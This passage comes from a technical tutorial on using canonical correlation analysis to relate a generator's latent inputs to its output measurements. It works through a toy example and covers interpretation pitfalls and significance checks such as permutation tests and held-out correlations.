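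Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with almost the same example as above. They generated 200 points where the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on these points. Near the data, the forest's predictions depended on $x_1$ alone. In the empty corners, where one input was high and the other low, they depended on both. Drawing the inputs independently puts many points in those corners, which makes $x_2$ look relevant.

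In a sense $x_2$ is relevant, because the trained forest does respond to it there. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that how to sample should depend on whether the goal is to understand the model or the data behind it. Someone who wants to steer a generator needs to understand the model, but it doesn't help to know how the generator responds to inputs that nobody will give it.

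The objection does not apply to raw noise, because the generator receives independent random numbers both in training and in use.

The way intermediate vectors are sampled can greatly affect image quality. Zhu and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to StyleGAN2's $w$ vectors, drew new vectors from it and compared the resulting images with real ones, using a standard distance on which lower is better. The distance was 76.63, compared with 2.81 for images generated in the ordinary way. An analysis of those samples would largely describe bad images. Drawing $z$ and recording the $w$ it produces avoids this problem, but the entries of $w$ then depend on one another, so the loadings have the same weakness as in the example of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

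Whitening can keep most of both advantages. When Zhu and colleagues drew the whitened entries independently from a normal distribution and converted them back, the distance was only 3.28. An analyst can therefore randomise the whitened entries and still get images nearly as good as usual.

With prompts, the experimenter can often choose features that combine freely. A cheap hotel with a high rating and few reviews is unusual but possible. Where some combinations make no sense, the experimenter can leave them out or draw each feature from the values that are plausible given the others. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to do the latter. They convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the other features and shuffle only the prediction errors. Restricting the variation this way reduces statistical power. If two features are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, only 1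 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance of each remains once the other is fixed, so the analyst needs many more samples to detect the same effect.

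## Computing the canonical pairs and reading the loadings

An invented generator, small enough to solve by hand, is a convenient way to follow the computation. It receives three latent numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its outputs have two measurements:

$$y_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad y_2 = z_1 + \frac{z_3^2 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first measurement, $y_1$, is a plain sum. The second, $y_2$, depends on $z_3$ only through its square, so $z_3 = 2$ and $z_3 = -2$ have the same effect. Subtracting 1 and dividing by √2 gives the squared term a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each measurement then has a variance of 2, half of which comes from $z_1$. The other half comes from $z_2$ in $y_1$ and from $z_3$ in $y_2$.

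The numbers for the toy generator are the exact values that an infinitely large sample would give. With a real generator, an analyst would estimate these quantities from a sample of outputs.

### The algorithm

Let $X$ be the table of inputs and $Y$ the table of output measurements, each with $n$ rows. The computation has eight steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column and divide by the column's standard deviation. The scaling is optional. It doesn't change the canonical correlations, but it puts the weights in standard units, so they no longer depend on whether a measurement is in volts or millivolts.
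2. Compute three covariance matrices: $S_{xx} = X^\top X/(n-1)$ for the inputs, $S_{yy} = Y^\top Y/(n-1)$ for the measurements, and $S_{xy} = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ between the two sets. After scaling, their entries are correlations, and $S_{xy}$ is the large table of input-output correlations that CCA is meant to condense.
3. Find $S_{xx}^{-1/2}$ and $S_{yy}^{-1/2}$, the matrices that whiten each set.
4. Multiply to get $M = S_{xx}^{-1/2}\, S_{xy}\, S_{yy}^{-1/2}$, which holds the correlations between the whitened inputs and the whitened measurements.
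5. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of $M$, which gives $M = U D V^\top$. The numbers on the diagonal of $D$ are the canonical correlations, in descending order.
6. Undo the whitening to get the weights of pair $k$: $a_k = S_{xx}^{-1/2} u_k$ and $b_k = S_{yy}^{-1/2} v_k$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the $k$-th columns of $U$ and $V$.
7. Compute the variates $X a_k$ and $Y b_k$. Each has a variance of 1.
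8. Correlate every column with the variates of its own set to get the loadings. For scaled columns these are $S_{xx} a_k$ and $S_{yy} b_k$.

Step 3 is the matrix version of dividing by a standard deviation. For a single variable with variance $s^2$, the inverse square root is $1/s$. For several variables, the software finds perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated, divides by the standard deviation along each, and rotates back to the original axes. The resulting entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

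Whitening makes the problem much simpler. Writing $c = S_{xx}^{1/2} a$ and $d = S_{yy}^{1/2} b$ gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(a^\top x, b^\top y) = \frac{a^\top S_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top S_{xx}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top S_{yy}\, b}} = \frac{c^\top M d}{\lVert c\rVert\, \lVert d\rVert}$$

The lengths of $c$ and $d$ cancel out, so only their directions matter. The SVD finds perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions such that $M$ connects each input direction to just one output direction. The strength of each connection is a singular value, and the largest is the highest correlation that any two directions can reach. As *Deriving canonical correlation analysis* points out, the later pairs need no separate search. Perpendicular directions in whitened space correspond to uncorrelated variates, so the SVD automatically makes each pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

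Hotelling solved the problem through eigenvalues, which are the squares of the canonical correlations. Karakasis and Saad recommend the SVD because it returns the correlations directly. The choice of solver doesn't change the correlations. In *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) ran three solvers on the same data and got the same canonical correlations each time.

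### The pairs of the toy generator

The inputs are already uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so $S_{xx}$ is the identity matrix and whitening leaves them alone. The other two matrices, after scaling, are

$$S_{yy} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 & 0.707 \\ 0.707 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The measurements correlate at 0.5 because both contain $z_1$. The bottom row of $S_{xy}$ belongs to $z_3$. It is zero because a high $y_2$ goes equally with large positive and large negative values of $z_3$. Whitening the measurements gives

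$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.577 & 0.577 \\ 0.789 & -0.211 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are easy to check by hand. For the first two inputs, $MM^\top$ has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The canonical correlations are their square roots, 1 and 0.577. The matching input directions are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. A list of input weights like these is called a canonical direction when it is treated as a direction in which to move the latent vector.

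| | Pair 1: weight | Pair 1: loading | Pair 2: weight | Pair 2: loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| $z_2$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | −0.707 | −0.707 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_1$ | 1 | 1 | −0.577 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.155 | 0.866 |
| Canonical correlation | 1 | | 0.577 | |

The first pair expresses the equation for $y_1$. Its input variate, $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, equals its output variate, $y_1/\sqrt{2}$.

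The second pair is stranger, since neither measurement is a difference between $z_1$ and $z_2$. The direction comes from the rule that later variates must be uncorrelated with earlier ones. The part of $y_2$ that does not correlate with $y_1$ is $y_2 - y_1/2$, and scaling it to a variance of 1 gives the output variate

$$\frac{2y_2 - y_1}{\sqrt{6}} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{6}} + \frac{z_3^2 - 1}{\sqrt{3}}$$

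A third of its variance comes from $z_1 - z_2$ and two thirds from $z_3$, so its correlation with $z_1 - z_2$ is √(1/3), or 0.577. A canonical direction therefore may not correspond to a mechanism in the generator. Here $z_1$ alone drives the linear part of $y_2$, which makes it a natural unit, but its direction lies halfway between the two directions that CCA returns.

The row for $z_3$ contains only zeros, even though $z_3$ supplies half the variance of $y_2$. CCA misses this contribution because $z_3$ enters as a square, which has no linear trend. The second canonical correlation hints at the missing dependence because it is below 1. If the inputs in the table completely determine the output, a canonical correlation below 1 means that the output variate depends on them nonlinearly.

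A scatterplot of the second pair's variates would show this more clearly. The squared term can't fall below zero, so no point can lie more than 0.577 below the line of best fit, but some lie far above it. Ordinary random noise would rarely produce such a sharp lower edge.

### One output measurement

With a single output measurement, $M$ has one column, so there is only one canonical pair. The input weights are then proportional to $S_{xx}^{-1} S_{xy}$, the coefficients in multiple regression, which predicts one variable from a weighted sum of others. The canonical correlation is the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. SAS's *Overview* of its CCA procedure introduces canonical correlation as a generalisation of multiple correlation.

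For $y_2$ alone, the direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the correlation is 0.707. For $y_1$ alone, the direction is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and the correlation is 1. For an analyst interested only in $y_2$, regression is therefore clearer than CCA on both measurements, because regression picks out $z_1$ while CCA spreads it over two pairs.

Regression is also at work when there are several measurements. In every pair with a canonical correlation $\rho_k$ above zero, the input weights satisfy

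$$a_k = \frac{1}{\rho_k}\, S_{xx}^{-1} S_{xy}\, b_k$$

These are the regression coefficients for predicting the output variate from the inputs, divided by the canonical correlation. The same holds in the other direction. Alternating between the two regressions can also find the first pair. If we start with $y_2$, regressing it on the inputs gives $z_1$. Regressing $z_1$ on the two scaled measurements gives equal weights, and regressing that sum on the inputs gives a multiple of $2z_1 + z_2$. The next two rounds give $5z_1 + 4z_2$ and $14z_1 + 13z_2$, which are close to the first canonical direction.

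### Weights or loadings

On the input side of the toy generator, the weights and the loadings are identical. This is no accident. If the inputs are independent and all have standard deviation $\sigma$, then $S_{xx} = \sigma^2 I$ before scaling, and the loading of input $j$ is

$$\operatorname{corr}(x_j,\, a^\top x) = \frac{\sigma^2 a_j}{\sigma \cdot 1} = \sigma a_j$$

When the inputs are independent and have equal variance, each input's loading is its weight times the same constant, so the loadings and weights point in the same direction. Harada and colleagues steered their heartbeat generator with the input loadings. Their random inputs met both conditions, so with enough samples the weights would have given the same direction. With few samples, chance correlations among the inputs make the loadings and weights differ.

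On the output side, weights and loadings usually differ because output measurements tend to correlate with one another. In the toy generator's first pair, $y_2$ has a weight of 0 because $y_1$ already determines $z_1 + z_2$ exactly, so $y_2$ can add nothing. It still has a loading of 0.5 because $y_2$ and the variate both depend on $z_1$ and tend to rise together. In the second pair, $y_1$ has a weight of −0.577 but a loading of 0. The output loadings are the numbers to use for predicting what else will change when one moves along a canonical direction.

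Slycat, the simulation-analysis program from Sandia National Laboratories, displays loadings. Like a generator, a simulation turns a list of input parameters into an output, and the user wants to know which inputs go with which features of that output. In *Ensemble Analysis of Electrical Circuit Simulations*, Crossno, Shead and colleagues call a group of related runs an ensemble and note that scientists can now run thousands of simulations to explore one problem.

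Slycat's *CCA Model Visualization* page describes three linked views. The most abstract has one column of loadings per canonical pair, a scatterplot shows how well the correlations describe each run, and a table holds the raw values. Selecting something in one view changes the selection in the others, so a user can go from a run that fits badly to the parameters that produced it. According to the documentation, Slycat shows loadings because they are closer to the original variables, whereas weights are hard to interpret and may hide redundancies in the data.

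The usual statistical argument for interpreting loadings is that they are more stable than weights. When two variables in a set correlate strongly, the data barely determine how to split the weight between them. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* warns that small changes in the input data can alter the weights substantially, and *Graph Canonical Coherence Analysis* (2026) gives the same reason for the common practice of interpreting loadings.

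Rencher (1988), in *On the Use of Correlations to Interpret Canonical Functions*, took the opposite view. He argued that loadings merely reproduce what one would learn from each variable separately, and are useless for judging a variable's importance in the context of the others. The regression formula above shows why. Multiplying both sides by $S_{xx}$ gives

$$\text{loading of } x_j = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(x_j,\, b_k^\top y)}{\rho_k}$$

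Inputs other than $x_j$ affect the right-hand side only through $b_k$ and $\rho_k$. This is why the unused input in the earlier two-input example had a loading of 0.9 despite a weight of 0.

A variable's canonical weight and loading can even have opposite signs. SAS's *Example 20.1* relates the body weight, waist and pulse of 20 middle-aged men to how many chin-ups, sit-ups and jumps they could do. In the first pair, body weight has a canonical weight of −0.78 but a loading of +0.62, while waist has a canonical weight of 1.58 and a loading of 0.93. Heavier men tended to have larger waists, which explains the positive loading for body weight. Its canonical weight is negative, SAS suggests, because among men with the same waist, the heavier ones would tend to be taller and leaner. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Both numbers are correct, and a reader who saw only one would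 misunderstand the role of body weight.

The evidence is mixed on whether loadings are more stable than weights. Thompson, in *Invariance on Multivariate Results*, simulated 64 research situations with 1,000 random samples each and found that sampling error affected both about equally, except perhaps when some variables within a set were very strongly correlated. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, found loadings easier to estimate than weights in synthetic data modelled on a study of the human gut. These results may be compatible, since biological data of this kind often contain many strongly correlated variables.

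Nimon, Henson and Gates argue in *Revisiting Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis* that reporting both is still not enough when variables correlate strongly. They recommend adding a commonality analysis, which separates the variance that one variable explains alone from the variance that several explain jointly.

For a generator, the most useful answer comes from ter Braak (1990), in *Interpreting Canonical Correlation Analysis through Biplots of Structure Correlations and Weights*, a paper about plotting both sets of variables in one picture. He showed that the loadings of both sets are the best choice for displaying the correlations between inputs and outputs. To display regression coefficients instead, one combines the weights of the predictors with the loadings of the variables they predict. In symbols, with scaled columns and $\ell_k$ for the list of output loadings, the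 table of coefficients is

$$S_{xx}^{-1} S_{xy} = \sum_k \rho_k\, a_k\, \ell_k^\top$$

A regression coefficient estimates how much a measurement changes when one input moves and the others stay fixed, which is what someone steering a generator wants to know. This is a reason to use weights for the inputs and loadings for the outputs. On the input side, the choice between weights and loadings makes no difference if the inputs are independent and have equal variance, but it matters when they are correlated, as in StyleGAN's intermediate vectors.

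### Signs

The overall sign of a pair is arbitrary, because multiplying all the weights on both sides by −1 leaves the correlation unchanged. Different software may return either version. In the second pair of Uurtio and colleagues' example, one solver gave the fourth input a weight of −0.83 and another gave it +0.98, with all the other signs reversed too. The sizes differ because the solvers scaled the weights differently.

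The signs of the loadings within a canonical pair show how variables on the two sides are related. *Listeners’ baseline autonomic states associated with distinct music-physiology response patterns*, a study of how the body responds to music, reads equal signs as meaning that a musical feature and a bodily response rise together, and opposite signs as meaning that one falls as the other rises. Reversing the signs on both sides doesn't affect this comparison, because the product of the two loadings stays the same. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) concludes that CCA can establish nothing about the specific direction of effects, which is too strong if it refers to the relation between the two sides.

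There is another trap, however. In the toy generator's first pair, $z_2$ and $y_2$ both have positive loadings, so by this rule $y_2$ should rise with $z_2$. But $z_2$ doesn't appear in the equation for $y_2$ at all. The rule describes only one pair's contribution to a correlation, and the contributions of different pairs can cancel:

| Input and measurement | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | Actual correlation |
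|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $y_1$ | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| $z_1$ and $y_2$ | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| $z_2$ and $y_1$ | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| $z_2$ and $y_2$ | 0.354 | −0.354 | 0 |

For $z_2$ and $y_2$, multiplying the two loadings by the canonical correlation gives 0.707 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.354 in the first pair and −0.707 × 0.866 × 0.577 = −0.354 in the second, so the two products cancel. The first pair's loadings correctly show that $z_1 + z_2$ as a whole correlates with $y_2$, but not which input is responsible. Before claiming that an input affects a measurement, it is worth checking their entry in $S_{xy}$.

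### Pairs with nearly equal correlations

If two canonical correlations are exactly equal, the individual pairs are not uniquely defined. Suppose the toy generator lost its squared term, so that $y_2 = z_1$. The two measurements would then determine both $z_1$ and $z_2$, since $z_2 = y_1 - y_2$. Any weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$ would correlate perfectly with some weighted sum of the measurements. One program might return $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the two input variates, and another might return $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. Both would be correct, because the data would determine only the plane that contains the two directions.

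With a finite sample, near-ties cause much the same problem. Uurtio and colleagues generated 60 cases with four inputs and three outputs. The first output was the third input plus noise, the second was the first input plus noise, and the third was the fourth input with its sign reversed, plus noise. The canonical correlations were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92. Although each relation linked one input to one output, the second canonical pair mixed them, with weights of −0.39, −0.37 and 0.85 on the three outputs. The largest weight was on the correct output, but the other two were far from zero.

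Some of this mixing came from chance correlations among the inputs, one of which reached −0.30. The near-tie between the second and third canonical correlations probably contributed too. They differed by only 0.02, and a canonical correlation of 0.94 estimated from 60 cases has a standard error of about 0.015, so another sample could easily have mixed the two relations in different proportions.

Wells and colleagues report that realistic datasets rarely have clear gaps between canonical correlations. In their simulations, the space spanned by the first few pairs was easier to estimate than the individual pairs. Generators may be especially prone to ties. If several measurements depend almost linearly on the inputs, several canonical correlations will be close to 1, because a generator without hidden randomness adds no noise to separate them. It is then safer to interpret the tied pairs as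 a group than to name each one. To get a definite direction within the group, one can regress a single measurement of interest on the inputs, as with $y_2$ above.

### How much of the output a pair accounts for

A canonical correlation measures how well two weighted sums match, not how much of the output those sums represent. SAS's *The CANCORR Procedure* warns that the first canonical correlation can be very large even when the variates of one set predict every variable in the other set poorly.

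The earlier example of two near-duplicate measurements is an extreme case, because their loadings on a variate built from their difference were only about 0.07 and −0.07. If the inputs determine that difference exactly, the canonical correlation is 1, but the pair accounts for only 0.07², or about 0.5%, of the variance of either measurement. Steering along that direction could therefore move the variate exactly as intended and still produce no visible change.

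A cross-loading, the correlation between a variable and the variate of the opposite set, takes this into account. It equals the variable's ordinary loading times the canonical correlation. The square of a measurement's cross-loading is the share of its variance that the pair's input variate explains. In the toy generator, $y_2$ has a cross-loading of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first pair and 0.866 × 0.577 = 0.5 in the second. Each pair therefore explains 25% of the variance of $y_2$, even though the first has a much higher canonical correlation.

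To summarise a pair in one number, Stewart and Love proposed a redundancy index in 1968. Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019), a blog post, explains the calculation. For the output side of pair $k$, with $q$ measurements and loadings $\ell_{jk}$, it is

$$\text{redundancy}_k = \rho_k^2 \times \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \ell_{jk}^2$$

The first factor is the share of the output variate's variance that the input variate explains, and the second is the average share of the measurements' variance that the output variate captures. The index has a different value for each side, and with a generator the output side is usually the interesting one.

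| | Canonical correlation squared | Average squared output loading | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Pair 2 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 0.75 |

In total, weighted sums of the inputs explain 75% of the output variance, including all of $y_1$ and half of $y_2$. The other 25% is the part of $y_2$ that comes from $z_3$. An analyst can check this total without running CCA by regressing each measurement on all the inputs and averaging the shares of variance explained.

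In SAS's fitness data, the first canonical correlation is 0.80, but the first body variate explains on average only 26% of the variance in the three exercises. It explains 42% of the variance in sit-ups, 34% in chin-ups and less than 2% in jumps.

The average also depends on which measurements are in the table. Adding a near-copy of $y_1$ to the toy generator's two measurements would raise the first pair's redundancy from 62.5% to about 75% without changing the generator. The squared cross-loadings of $y_1$ and $y_2$ in that pair would stay at 1 and 0.25, so it is better to report them separately for each measurement.

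## Checking that the correlations are not noise

CCA finds the weights that maximize the correlation in a finite sample, so it fits chance patterns along with real ones. Even if the inputs had no effect on the outputs, the first canonical correlation would be above zero, and it could be very high.

### Why unrelated data correlate

With one input, one output measurement and two samples, the correlation is 1 or −1 whatever the numbers are, because two points lie on a straight line. With two inputs, one measurement and three samples, a plane passes through all three points, so a weighted sum of the inputs again matches the measurement perfectly. Each additional weight lets CCA fit one more sample.

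*Canonical Correlation Analysis: review* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) explains the general case with geometry. Each variable is a vector with one entry per sample. With $n$ samples, and after subtracting the means, these vectors lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The weighted sums of $p$ inputs fill a $p$-dimensional part of that space, and those of $q$ measurements fill a $q$-dimensional part. If $p + q$ is greater than $n - 1$, the two parts must share at least a line, as two planes through the centre of a room do. Any vector on that line is a weighted sum of the inputs and also of the measurements, so the two sums have a correlation of exactly 1. For a heartbeat generator with 96 inputs and 7 measurements, this happens with 103 or fewer traces.

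With more samples, the fit to noise is no longer perfect, but it weakens slowly. A regression of one measurement on $p$ unrelated inputs over $n$ traces explains, on average, a share $p/(n-1)$ of its variance. For 96 inputs and 1,000 traces, that is 9.6%, or a correlation of about 0.31. CCA can also choose the combination of the seven measurements that happens to fit best, which raises the correlation further.

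For large samples there is a simple formula for the result. With $c_1 = p/n$ and $c_2 = q/n$, the first canonical correlation between two unrelated sets will be close to

$$\sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)} + \sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)}$$

Bykhovskaya and Gorin trace the formula above to Wachter, who in 1980 derived the distribution of the squared correlations when the two sets of variables are unrelated. The formula is the square root of that distribution's upper edge. In 2008 Johnstone proved that the largest squared correlation converges to this edge as $p$, $q$ and $n$ grow in proportion. When $p + q = n$, the formula gives exactly 1.

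| Traces | Traces per variable | Noise ceiling for 96 inputs and 7 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 971 | 0.04 |

The largest value can exceed the ceiling. For 1,000 traces, Johnstone's result also implies that the largest value averages about 0.37 and exceeds 0.40 in roughly one run in twenty.

The theorem assumes normally distributed data, but Bykhovskaya and Gorin's proof sketch requires this for only one of the two sets. A generator with normal latent inputs therefore meets the condition, whatever the distribution of its output measurements. For other distributions, *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) gives the same spread if the entries are independent and extreme values are rare enough. Seven measurements of one heartbeat are hardly independent, so with uniform inputs the formula is a quick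 guide and a permutation test is safer.

### Real relations in small samples

Noise also distorts a relation that does exist. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give formulas for normally distributed data with one true canonical pair. The pair stands out from the noise only if its true correlation exceeds

$$\left[\frac{c_1 c_2}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}\right]^{1/4}$$

Below this threshold, the first sample canonical correlation is at the noise ceiling, as it would be if there were no relation. Above it, the sample correlation overestimates the true one, and the estimated variates point partly in the wrong direction. The table applies their formulas to the heartbeat example, with a true correlation of 0.30.

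| Traces | Weakest true correlation that stands out | What a true 0.30 looks like | Angle between estimated and true input variate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.82 (same as noise) | – |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 47° |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 17° |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6° |

The last column matters most for steering. At 47 degrees, a step along the estimated direction moves the true variate only about two thirds as far as intended. The rest of the step changes input combinations that have no linear relation to the measurements.

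A common rule of thumb is to use ten samples per variable, which here means 1,030 traces. Whether that is enough depends on how strong the correlation is. If the true correlation is 0.9, 1,000 traces would give an estimate of 0.91 and a direction about 9 degrees off, which is fine for most purposes. With a true correlation of 0.3, the same number would leave the direction about half wrong. The first pair of a generator is often strongly correlated, so the rule may well work for that pair but fail for the weaker ones after it.

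### What happened in brain imaging

Researchers who relate brain scans to behaviour have often run into this problem, because scanning people is expensive. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) studied it by generating two sets of normally distributed variables with exactly one relation between them, whose strength and weights they chose in advance. This let them run CCA on samples of different sizes and measure how far its estimates were from the true values.

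In their main simulation, each set had 8 variables. For each correlation strength, they made 25 versions of the model with different true weights and drew 100 samples of each size from every version. Small samples gave correlations that were too high and weights that were even less reliable. When the true correlation was 0.3, two small samples from the same model gave weight patterns that barely resembled each other. Loadings didn't solve the problem, because their error and stability depended on sample size in much the same way.

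Helmer and colleagues then asked how many samples would give a 90% chance of detecting the relation and an error of at most 10% in the correlation, weights, variates and loadings. For a true correlation of 0.3, they found that this takes about 50 samples per variable, counting both sets, or 5,150 traces in the heartbeat example. The formulas behind the table above agree well with this. By those formulas, the input variate estimated from 5,150 traces would be 24 degrees from the true one, a cosine of 0.92, which is just within the 10% limit on weight error.

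Published studies fell far short of this. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 analyses from 31 publications, most of which had fewer than 10 samples per variable. The number of samples per variable alone predicted the reported correlations with an $R^2$ of 0.83, although the studies used different brain scans and behavioural measures.

They also tested CCA on two large collections of real scans, reducing the brain data and the behavioural data to 100 variables each. In the Human Connectome Project, with 948 people, the weights differed between separate groups of people, even though a permutation test found a significant relation. This is not surprising, because the noise ceiling for 200 variables and 948 people is about 0.61. In the UK Biobank, with 20,000 people, the ceiling is 0.14. The correlation there settled near 0.5 on both the data used for fitting and new data, and the weights became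 stable.

Someone studying a generator can avoid most of this trouble, because generating another 100,000 heartbeats takes only computing time. Samples are still scarce when each output costs money (as with a commercial language model), when people have to rate the outputs, or when the inputs are prompts from real users.

### Held-out correlation

The first check is the held-out correlation, which is measured on a second batch of outputs generated from fresh latent vectors. The variates for this batch should be computed with the means, standard deviations and weights from the first batch, because running CCA again would fit the new noise.

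For a pure-noise pair, the held-out correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of new traces. With 10,000 new traces that is 0.01, so a held-out correlation of 0.05 would be good evidence of a real but very weak relation. About half of pure-noise pairs will have a negative held-out correlation, which can't happen in the batch that CCA fitted.

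A held-out correlation measures how well the estimated weights work. Because those weights aren't the best possible ones, it tends to lie below the true canonical correlation. In the example with 1,000 traces and a true correlation of 0.30, the first batch would give about 0.44 and the second roughly 0.2. Helmer and colleagues found that the overestimate and the underestimate were about the same size. A wide gap between the two numbers therefore suggests that the first batch was too small, and with a generator one can enlarge it until the gap closes.

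*Asymmetric canonical correlation analysis of Riemannian and high-dimensional data* (Buenfil and Lila, 2024) reports a particularly wide gap between fitted and held-out correlations. The study used data from 1,003 people in the Human Connectome Project to relate 150 measures of lifestyle, background and psychology to how activity in different brain systems varied together during a 15-minute scan. The first pair had a correlation of 0.259 in the data used to fit it, but only 0.075 in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing. The shared variance falls from 6.7% to 0.6%.

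Buenfil and Lila nevertheless interpret the pair. They place people with better scores for vocabulary and processing speed at one end and people who had used cannabis or opiates at the other, and they suggest that the first group may have grown restless in the scanner. Earlier work found a similar behavioural pattern, which lends this one some support. But with about 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.075 is only a little over two standard errors from zero, which seems weak evidence for an interpretation of 39 selected measures.

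The second batch stops being a fair test once it has influenced the analysis. If an analyst tries five sets of output measurements and keeps the one with the highest held-out correlation, that correlation is again too high. A third batch, used only once at the end, gives a fair estimate.

### Permutation test

A permutation test measures how high a correlation the same procedure finds when the latent vectors and outputs are unrelated. The analyst shuffles the rows of the output table, so that each output is paired with the latent vector of a different output, and runs the whole CCA again. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 first canonical correlations that are due to chance. If only a few of them reach the original value, chance is an unlikely explanation for it. Unlike the noise-ceiling formula, the test uses the actual measurements, including their skewness and jumps.

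With a generator, one can instead keep the output table and replace the input table with new random latent vectors. This works as well as shuffling because the new vectors had no influence on those outputs.

The simple test works only for the first pair. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* shows that it finds too many significant results among the later pairs. Suppose the first pair is real and everything else is noise. The second canonical correlation is then the highest that CCA can find in the remaining noise. Shuffling turns the first pair into noise too, so the second correlation in a shuffled table is only the second highest that CCA can find in noise. The test therefore compares the original table's second correlation with values that tend to be too low, which makes it look more significant than it is.

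The remedy is to remove the earlier pairs before shuffling. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run CCA once and replace the original variables with the canonical variates. If one set has more variables than the other, add the leftover combinations of the larger set, so that no information disappears.
2. To test pair $k$, drop the variates of all earlier pairs from both tables.
3. Shuffle what remains, run CCA on it, and record the first correlation.
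4. Start with pair 1 and stop at the first pair that fails the test. All later pairs count as unproven too.

Simple shuffling can also give too many false positives if the analyst first subtracts the effect of a nuisance variable, such as the class of the heartbeat, from every column. This happens because the subtraction makes the rows slightly dependent on one another. Analysing each class separately avoids the problem.

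For a generator, the main weakness of the permutation test is that large samples make it too easy to pass. With 100,000 traces the noise ceiling is 0.04, so a first correlation of 0.06 would be clearly significant but useless in practice. Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data*, observed the same effect in partial least squares, a method closely related to CCA that maximises covariance instead of correlation. They related the thickness of 64 brain regions to 17 lifestyle risk factors. As they increased the sample towards 20,000 people, all 17 possible pairs tended to become significant. They recommend also checking how strong a pair is and how stable it is across random halves of the data.

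Danyluik and colleagues also warn that many programs for this method rotate each shuffled result to resemble the original one before comparing them, which can produce false alarms. They tested this on two unrelated sets of random numbers, one with 90 variables and the other with 10. Depending on which set the program rotated, the first pair came out as significant at nearly every sample size. Without the rotation, false alarms were rare.

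### Bootstrapped loadings

A pair can pass both tests while its loadings remain uncertain. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty from a single batch. One draws $n$ rows at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats, runs CCA on the new table and records the loadings. After 1,000 or more rounds, the middle 95% of each loading's values forms an interval. If the interval for an input includes zero, the sign of its loading is uncertain.

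The sign of each pair is arbitrary, so one has to align the signs across rounds before computing the intervals. Otherwise a loading of 0.8 may appear as 0.8 in half of the rounds and −0.8 in the other half. Its average would then be near zero and its interval would run from −0.8 to 0.8, even though the result is stable. A simple solution is to compute the new input variate on the original rows, correlate it with the original input variate, and reverse all the signs of that pair, on both sides, if the correlation is negative.

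Pairs with nearly equal correlations can also swap places, so one should match each new pair to the original pair it resembles most. Danyluik and colleagues followed the convention in their field and rotated every bootstrap result towards the original. Rotation corrects swaps and sign flips together, but it can also hide real instability by improving poor matches.

Because a bootstrap sample repeats some rows, it contains only about 63% of the original ones, which causes a further problem when there are many variables. A bootstrap sample from 150 traces would include about 95 different ones, fewer than the 103 variables in the heartbeat example, so every round would produce perfect correlations. With a generator, it is better to skip the bootstrap and draw 20 or 50 fresh batches, each as large as the original. The spread of their loadings shows the sampling error directly, and only the signs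 still need to be aligned.

Stable results can still be wrong. Helmer and colleagues found that partial least squares, the covariance-based method that Danyluik and colleagues studied, gave fairly similar weights across small samples even when those weights were far from the true ones. Its weights were biased towards the direction in which each set varies most, whether or not that direction was related to the other set. CCA weights did not have this bias.

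### A second training run

All the checks so far concern one trained network. Finding out whether another network with the same design behaves the same way requires training it from a different random seed and repeating the analysis.

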